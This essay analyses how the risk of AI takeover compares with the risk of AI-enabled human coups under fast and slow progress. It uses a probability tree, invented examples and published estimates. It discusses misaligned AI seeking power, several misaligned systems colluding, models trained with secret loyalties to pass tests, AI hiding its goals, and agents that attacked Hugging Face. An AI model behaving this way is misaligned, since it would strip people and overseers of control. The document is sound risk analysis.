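Governments can change how many projects lead AI development. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project for the United States and its allies with several competing ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, though regulation might restrain it too. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine one another's systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

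It is unclear how combining Western AI projects into one would affect the race with China. Pooling chips might speed up Western research and give the United States a longer lead, which it could later use to pause development. But China could respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, and a pause might be politically difficult for a project founded to beat China. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government with security, but foreign spies would try harder to break into it.

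Forethought is most confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor to check it, and it would work more closely with the government than several companies could. Forethought suggests safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or banning the project from lobbying politicians. But the project's leaders could abandon these rules once they were powerful enough, whereas companies with competitors have to keep selling to survive.

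Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it stresses that the answer is very unclear. Much depends on how likely a takeover is, relative to a coup, before any merger. If a merger cut the risk of takeover by a fifth and doubled the risk of a coup, it would lower the total risk only if a takeover was originally more than five times as likely as a coup. Forethought doubts that a merger would significantly reduce the risk of takeover.

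An international project would keep a single leading developer but divide control of it among countries. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says most of the benefit would come from combining a monopoly on AGI with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a coalition of democracies, so that the other members could oppose a government that became authoritarian. Members would have fixed shares of the vote, because a country might otherwise gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after a set number of years, and members would then negotiate a new one.

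Countries outside the coalition would need a share of the benefits and credible promises that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. Without these, they would have more reason to steal the models or attack the project. The members would also need a practical way to stop the country hosting the data centres from ignoring their votes.

### Proposals to pace development

Slowing down is difficult for one company acting alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the problem to the prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do.

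In July 2026, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help solve this problem. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked for help developing the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, which is a much weaker request than an immediate pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. According to Willison (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, who leads the company Safe Superintelligence, also signed.

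OpenAI supported the idea in similarly cautious terms. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes the company as believing that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced the company to pause training, and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. The pause shows that a leading company can stop for a while after a serious incident, but it is little evidence that competitors would stop too, or that any company would stop before an incident.

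If every leading developer slowed down, a lead of the same length would mean a smaller capability gap, so a rogue system or a company's executives would find it harder to overpower everyone else. American companies could slow down on their own only until foreign rivals caught up. A lasting slowdown would therefore need an agreement between governments and a way to verify compliance.

The case for preparing early is that governments act slowly. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Zvi warns that if companies and governments do not prepare in advance, they may be unable to coordinate, or may have to use much worse methods. A hastily created emergency power to shut down AI projects would also be useful to a president planning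 a coup, so who controls it, and who can overrule them, should be decided before anyone needs it.

Pacing would also affect how many developers share the lead. In the summer of 2026, another open letter defended open-weight models as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign it. Willison recounts that Amodei instead warned about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with better AI than America's. Amodei called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, or training one model on another's answers. He also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

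A crackdown on distillation would slow the followers, which could reduce misuse but would leave the leaders further ahead. Slowing the leaders while open-weight models continued to improve would narrow the gap. Courts, journalists and opposition parties would then have better AI for resisting a takeover or a coup, but terrorists and criminals would have better AI too.

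## How the probability divides between takeover and coup

A large capability gap can benefit either an AI system or the people who command it. Anything that makes such a gap less likely therefore lowers the risk of both outcomes, but it does not by itself make one likelier relative to the other. A small probability tree shows why. It has four quantities:

- *G* is the chance that one project gets far enough ahead to seize control.
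- *M* is the chance that, if it does, its AI is misaligned and seeks power.
- *a* is the chance that an AI system seeking power from this position succeeds.
- *h* is the chance that, if the AI does not seek power for itself, people use it to seize power and succeed.

Multiplying along the branches gives

chance of takeover = *G* × *M* × *a*

chance of coup = *G* × (1 − *M*) × *h*

takeover / coup = (*M* × *a*) / ((1 − *M*) × *h*)

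*G* cancels in the last line. If slower progress made a gap half as likely and changed nothing else, both risks would halve and their ratio would stay the same. Takeoff speed can therefore change the ratio only through *M*, *a* and *h*, or because some takeovers and coups need no gap. Faster progress probably raises *M*, since developers have less time to correct misalignment. Rivals with comparable AI lower both *a* and *h*.

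### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the probabilities combine. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *h* is 0.2, so a misaligned AI with a large lead usually succeeds, while the people in charge of an aligned one usually don't try to seize power, or try and fail. Suppose also that there is a 2 per cent risk of a coup that needs no gap, such as one by a president whose robot army obeys every order.

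| | Fast, with one leader | Slow and shared |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sufficient gap (*G*) | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that the leading AI is misaligned and seeks power (*M*) | 30% | 20% |
| Takeover | 9% | 1.2% |
| Coup that needs a gap | 7% | 1.6% |
| Coup that needs no gap | 2% | 2% |
| All coups | 9% | 3.6% |
| Takeover's share of the total risk | 50% | 25% |

Both risks are much lower in the slow, shared world, but the risk of takeover falls further. This is partly because some coups need no gap, so lowering *G* does not make them less likely. If *G* fell to 10 per cent and *M* stayed at 30 per cent, the chance of takeover would be 1.8 per cent and that of a coup 3.4 per cent, so takeover's share of the combined risk would be about 35 per cent. The fall in *M* accounts for the rest of the change in share.

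So far, every takeover in the example has needed a gap. If each world also has a further 2 per cent risk of a takeover that needs none, the fast world has an 11 per cent chance of takeover and a 9 per cent chance of a coup, while the slow one has 3.2 and 3.6 per cent. Takeover's share of the combined risk then falls only from 55 per cent in the fast world to 47 per cent in the slow one. Anyone who expects slow progress to leave coups as the main danger is therefore assuming that AI systems rarely gain control gradually, or by cooperating across companies.

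Davidson gives a reason to doubt that assumption in The Cognitive Revolution interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. If one company's training methods produce misaligned AI, other companies' methods probably do too, and perhaps ten misaligned systems could then collude. But one chief executive ordering a secret loyalty is much weaker evidence that others have done the same, and many ambitious people at rival companies would find it hard to seize power together. On this argument, extra developers do more to prevent coups than to prevent takeovers.

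Better alignment also lowers the risk of takeover but raises the risk of a coup, because plotters more often have AI that will do what they want. In the fast world, cutting *M* by 10 percentage points lowers the chance of takeover by 3 points and raises the chance of a coup by 1 point. The total falls as long as *a* is larger than *h*. With *a* at 0.6 and *h* at 0.2, the two risks that need a gap are equal when *M* is 25 per cent.

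Finally, *G* cancels only if both outcomes need a gap of the same size. People who already hold office or command troops may be able to seize their own country with a smaller gap. Suppose the chance of a gap large enough for a coup in the slow world is 20 per cent, while the chance of one large enough for a takeover is still 10 per cent. Without the extra takeover risk, the chance of a coup rises to 5.2 per cent, more than four times the chance of a takeover. Slower progress can therefore change the split even if it doesn't affect alignment.

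### Coups that hand power to misaligned AI

In the tree, people stage coups only with AI that does not seek power for itself. But in practice, plotters could wrongly trust a misaligned system and later lose power to it. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that a president who knew the AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it a robot army, but one who thought it was loyal might do so.

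For this reason, Davidson doubts that solving alignment would greatly increase the number of attempted coups, unless everyone knew it had been solved. Overconfident plotters would try even if it hadn't been. Alignment does change who remains in control afterwards. The tree counts only final outcomes, so some of the extra coups caused by a lower *M* in the example above can be attempts that would otherwise have ended in a takeover.

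An attempted coup may also make a takeover easier. A commenter on Forethought's summary of its coup report pointed out that coup leaders have to trust their AI to seize power for them and cannot easily use people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the plan. Suppose, for illustration, that plotters attempt a coup in a fifth of the cases in which the leading AI is misaligned, and that each attempt raises the AI's chance of success from 60 to 90 per cent. In the fast world, the chance of a takeover through a gap would then rise from 9 to 9.9 per cent.

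Davidson finds it very plausible that a misaligned AI could nudge someone who was already tempted to seize power, then carry out the coup in a way that let it take over later. He does not expect AI to have hypnotic powers of persuasion, though, and he thinks leaders who seize power will mostly do it for ordinary human reasons. Checks that prevent any one person from gaining so much power would also block this route, so even people who worry only about AI takeover have a reason to support them.

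Fear of misalignment might deter some coup plotters. Filan, AXRP's host, suggested that a company able to give its AI a hidden loyalty should worry that the AI has hidden goals of its own. He argued that the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life and might not risk even a one-in-twenty chance of causing an AI takeover.

Davidson was not convinced, because a company could have strong evidence from its own tests that the system was aligned. It might also have already accepted a similar risk when it decided to deploy the system, and training the AI to be loyal would not obviously make that risk much larger. He did accept that plotters would probably want to spread their AI through the army faster than a company normally would, which would give a company worried about misalignment a reason to hold back. *h* therefore depends partly on how dangerous people believe their AI to be,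 and is highest when they believe it is safe.

### When one outcome prevents the other

The tree also leaves out the order in which events happen. Davidson strongly expects secret loyalties to become technically possible before AI systems can hide goals of their own. A company could use a million capable AI systems to work out how to build a secret loyalty into a model and train it to pass the relevant tests, while a misaligned model would have to work out by itself how to pass tests it had never seen. If he is right, some coups could happen before a takeover was possible, and a coup that ended the race between companies might prevent a takeover.

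One commenter on Forethought's summary drew from this the uncomfortable conclusion that anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10 per cent should apparently prefer a human coup. The argument assumes that a coup would lose a tenth of the value of the future, that an AI takeover would lose nearly all of it, and that a coup would rule out a later takeover.

The reply was that if an AI system seizes a country and hands it to the person who gave the order, its developers were probably doing well at alignment, so an AI takeover was already unlikely. Without the coup, then, probably nobody would have seized control.

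The strength of this evidence depends on how often misaligned AI would leave the coup leader in place. Suppose that 30 of every 100 coups use misaligned AI, and that aligned systems always leave the leader in place while misaligned ones do so one time in ten. The leader then stays in place in 73 cases, and the AI is misaligned in only 3 of them, or about 4 per cent. But another participant objected that misaligned AI might find a human figurehead useful for some time, for example in dealing with other countries. If misaligned systems kept the leader in place half the time, the AI would be misaligned in 15 of 85 cases, or about 18 per cent, and the apparent success of a coup would be much weaker evidence that the leader was really in control.

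The discussion also did not settle how much danger a coup would remove. A coup might end competition inside one country while the international race continued, unless that country was far enough ahead to end that race too. If the AI systems were certain to displace the leader eventually, the coup would only be a stage in a takeover.

The chance that a coup prevents a later takeover has little effect on the total risk when both risks are small. If a 5 per cent risk of a coup comes before a 10 per cent risk of takeover, coups reduce the risk of takeover by at most half a percentage point. If the risks are 20 and 80 per cent, coups could reduce it by 16 points, and eliminating coups would lower the total risk only from 84 to 80 per cent. So the more likely someone thinks a takeover is, the less they gain by preventing coups alone, even if they optimistically assume that coup leaders would keep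 control of their AI.

### Published estimates

People in AI safety put the chance of AI takeover anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent, according to EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*. Estimates of the chance of an AI-enabled coup are much rarer, and few people have published both.

Davidson gave estimates in two 2025 interviews, the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* and the AXRP episode. Later that year, Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* reported guesses from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks down probabilities that Christiano published in 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander gave his estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026). A survey by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and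 Jonas Schuett (2021) asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to divide the risk between scenarios.

| Estimate | Takeover | Coup | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021 | About half | No separate figure | Shares of the existential catastrophes that AI could cause, if one occurs |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | No separate figure | Includes takeover by AI that earlier AI systems build |
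| Davidson, July 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution | Not given | About 10% | A coup in the United States within 30 years |
| Davidson, August 2025, in AXRP | About 10% | About 10% | A coup in the United States, with no time limit given |
| AI Futures Project, October 2025 | Not given | 2% to 20% | A chief executive uses AI to become dictator, if there is no AI takeover |
| Alexander, 2026, in Astral Codex Ten | 20% | No separate figure | The first AI systems that people could no longer stop want to eliminate humanity |

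None of these figures separates a fast takeoff from a slow one, and no two rows measure quite the same thing.

Only Davidson gives a number for each outcome, and he calls his 10 per cent for a coup "very made up". He thinks it quite likely that a few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders will want somewhat more power. He is less sure that anyone would take an egregious step, such as ordering that an AI be made secretly loyal, or that the plan would work. A 40 per cent chance for each of these two steps would give 16 per cent overall, which he treats as roughly in the range of 10. He also wondered whether the figure should be higher, since either a company or a head of state could stage the coup.

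His coup estimate covers only the United States, so his figure for a coup in any major country, including China and Russia, would presumably be higher. He put the risk in the United States at about 2 per cent over 30 years if existing political trends continued without AI, which suggests that AI accounts for most of the risk he estimates.

The AI Futures range of 2 to 20 per cent applies only if AI does not take over, so it needs converting before it can be compared with a takeover estimate. For someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60 per cent, it becomes 0.8 to 8 per cent overall. The range also differs from *h*, which assumes that a company has already gained a decisive lead. In the invented example, the figure equivalent to the AI Futures range is about 10 per cent in the fast world and under 4 per cent in the slow one. Both fall inside the range, so it is too wide to distinguish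 between them. The range also covers only a lone chief executive, and the chance rises if a group could seize power together.

Some readers thought even that was too high. A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* guessed that a secretly loyal AI using subtle political manipulation could raise a chief executive's odds of becoming world dictator at most tenfold, for example from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. The commenter had low confidence in this limit and noted that AI loyal to an executive could cause harm in many other ways.

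Several of the other estimates combine coups with different disasters. Christiano, for example, gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Of those 46 points, 22 are for AI takeover and 9 are for most people dying from other causes, such as war. Most permanent dictatorships would fall in the remaining 15, along with any other lasting mistake that left most people alive.

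Alexander's figures have the same difficulty. If the first unstoppable AI systems do not want to eliminate humanity, he sees a 30 per cent chance of some other permanent loss, or 24 per cent overall. That figure includes losses from partly misaligned AI, AI loyal to an abhorrent regime, nuclear war and engineered disease. He also thinks most dictators with complete security and abundant wealth would have little reason to be brutal, so many successful coups would not count towards the 24 per cent.

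In the survey, about half of the probability went to three scenarios in which AI systems gain control: a rapid takeover by a single system and Christiano's two more gradual scenarios. War and misuse together received 26 per cent, and other causes 25 per cent. Respondents could have put a coup under misuse or other causes, or left it out because they did not consider it an existential catastrophe. The percentages are shares of the total probability each respondent gave to existential catastrophe, so two people who both assigned half to takeover could put its probability at 1 per cent and 40 per cent.

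Definitions of takeover vary too. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Greenblatt, counts only takeovers by misaligned systems that no human group controls. It also excludes power that AI systems acquire by paying for it or trading with people, if the systems largely keep their side of the deals. If people gradually and voluntarily sold the economy to AI, that might not count as a takeover under this definition, although people could end up just as powerless as if it had been taken from them.

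Estimates that depend on speed are even harder to find. When asked about the next five years, Davidson said he would see no risk of a coup if automated AI research could not cause an intelligence explosion. Alexander thinks a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and several years could lower the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team working in a rush. Only part of that difference is due to speed, because the teams also differ in talent and resources.

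Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts his plans partly by how much time developers have for safety work. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and the US government might secure one to three. A leading company might have two to nine months to use, and a small safety team in an otherwise unwilling company would have almost none. These cases suggest how *M* might vary with the length of a lead, but the split between takeover and coup also depends on who secures the time. A government that takes control of AI development to gain three years for safety work could lower *M* but raise *h*.

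### Why people reach different ratios

People can agree or disagree about which danger is larger whether or not they expect the same takeoff. *We made a map of the doom debate* notes that people also disagree about which AI threat is worst, with takeover and concentration of power among the candidates. The tree can reproduce the main positions with *a* fixed at 0.6 and *h* at 0.2. The numbers are again invented.

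| View | *G* | *M* | Takeover without a gap | Coup without a gap | All takeovers | All coups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is very hard | 50% | 90% | 2% | 2% | 29% | 3% |
| Coups are about as likely as takeover | 50% | 25% | 2% | 2% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| AI spreads slowly and people stay in control | 2% | 25% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| AI spreads slowly and people gradually lose control | 2% | 25% | 8% | 2% | 8.3% | 2.3% |

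Someone who thinks alignment is very hard has little reason to worry about who controls the leading AI, because probably nobody does. Halving *h* in the first row lowers the total risk only from 32 to 31.5 per cent. Halving *M* lowers it to 23 per cent, even though coups become more than twice as likely. On this view, most people who tried to seize power with advanced AI would lose it to the AI, so safeguards against coups are useful mainly because they stop people from giving the AI control.

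One can accept the second row without believing that people are more dangerous than misaligned AI. If a system that seeks power is three times as likely to get it as a person with aligned AI, the two risks are equal when three-quarters of leading systems are aligned. If nine-tenths are aligned, a coup is as likely as a takeover even if people seize power in only one case in 15. Davidson thinks it is easier to show that people will seek power, since many heads of state and technology executives already do, while researchers still disagree about whether AI systems will.

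Alexander has a similar value of *M*, but he doubts that a company could stage a coup. The chief executive would need help from members of the alignment team and from security staff who ought to notice unauthorised changes to the AI's values. He compares this to a hospital director persuading doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. The comparison is weaker if AI has already replaced the staff who might refuse to help or reveal the plot. Alexander finds a coup by a government more frightening, though he expects Americans to have many chances to discover and prevent one.

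Ranking coups beside takeover can also reflect priorities rather than probabilities. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* places the problem among the most pressing in the world, but ranks AI takeover first. Davidson also puts coups second in importance, but thinks extra work on them is worth more at present because fewer people work on them. Someone could accept that argument and still believe that takeover is several times as likely as a coup.

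For people who expect AI to spread slowly, *G* is so small that *M*, *a* and *h* hardly affect the ratio. Almost all the risk comes from routes that need no gap, and the last two rows of the table differ only in how often AI gains control by such a route. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people in charge of AI, which makes gradual takeover unlikely and coups the larger share of a small total risk. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of decisions, so they could accept the same forecast of slow progress and still consider loss of control much more likely than a coup.

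Coups by this route need less advanced AI than those that depend on a gap. Davidson thinks today's systems could already help a government monitor its citizens and censor the internet, worsening an existing decline in democracy. They could not yet give one person complete control. The chance of a coup in a slow takeoff therefore depends partly on whether "coup" includes this gradual erosion or only the final step, when a leader no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

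Slow progress may also leave a country exposed for longer. If the risk of a coup without a gap is 0.1 per cent a year, it adds up to 0.5 per cent over five years but 3 per cent over 30. Davidson expects the most dangerous period to pass once AI systems run much of the government and army, if their designers built them to obey the law and preserve the balance of power. He thinks that in a fast takeoff, whether a coup happens could be decided within a single four-year term, with no election in between.
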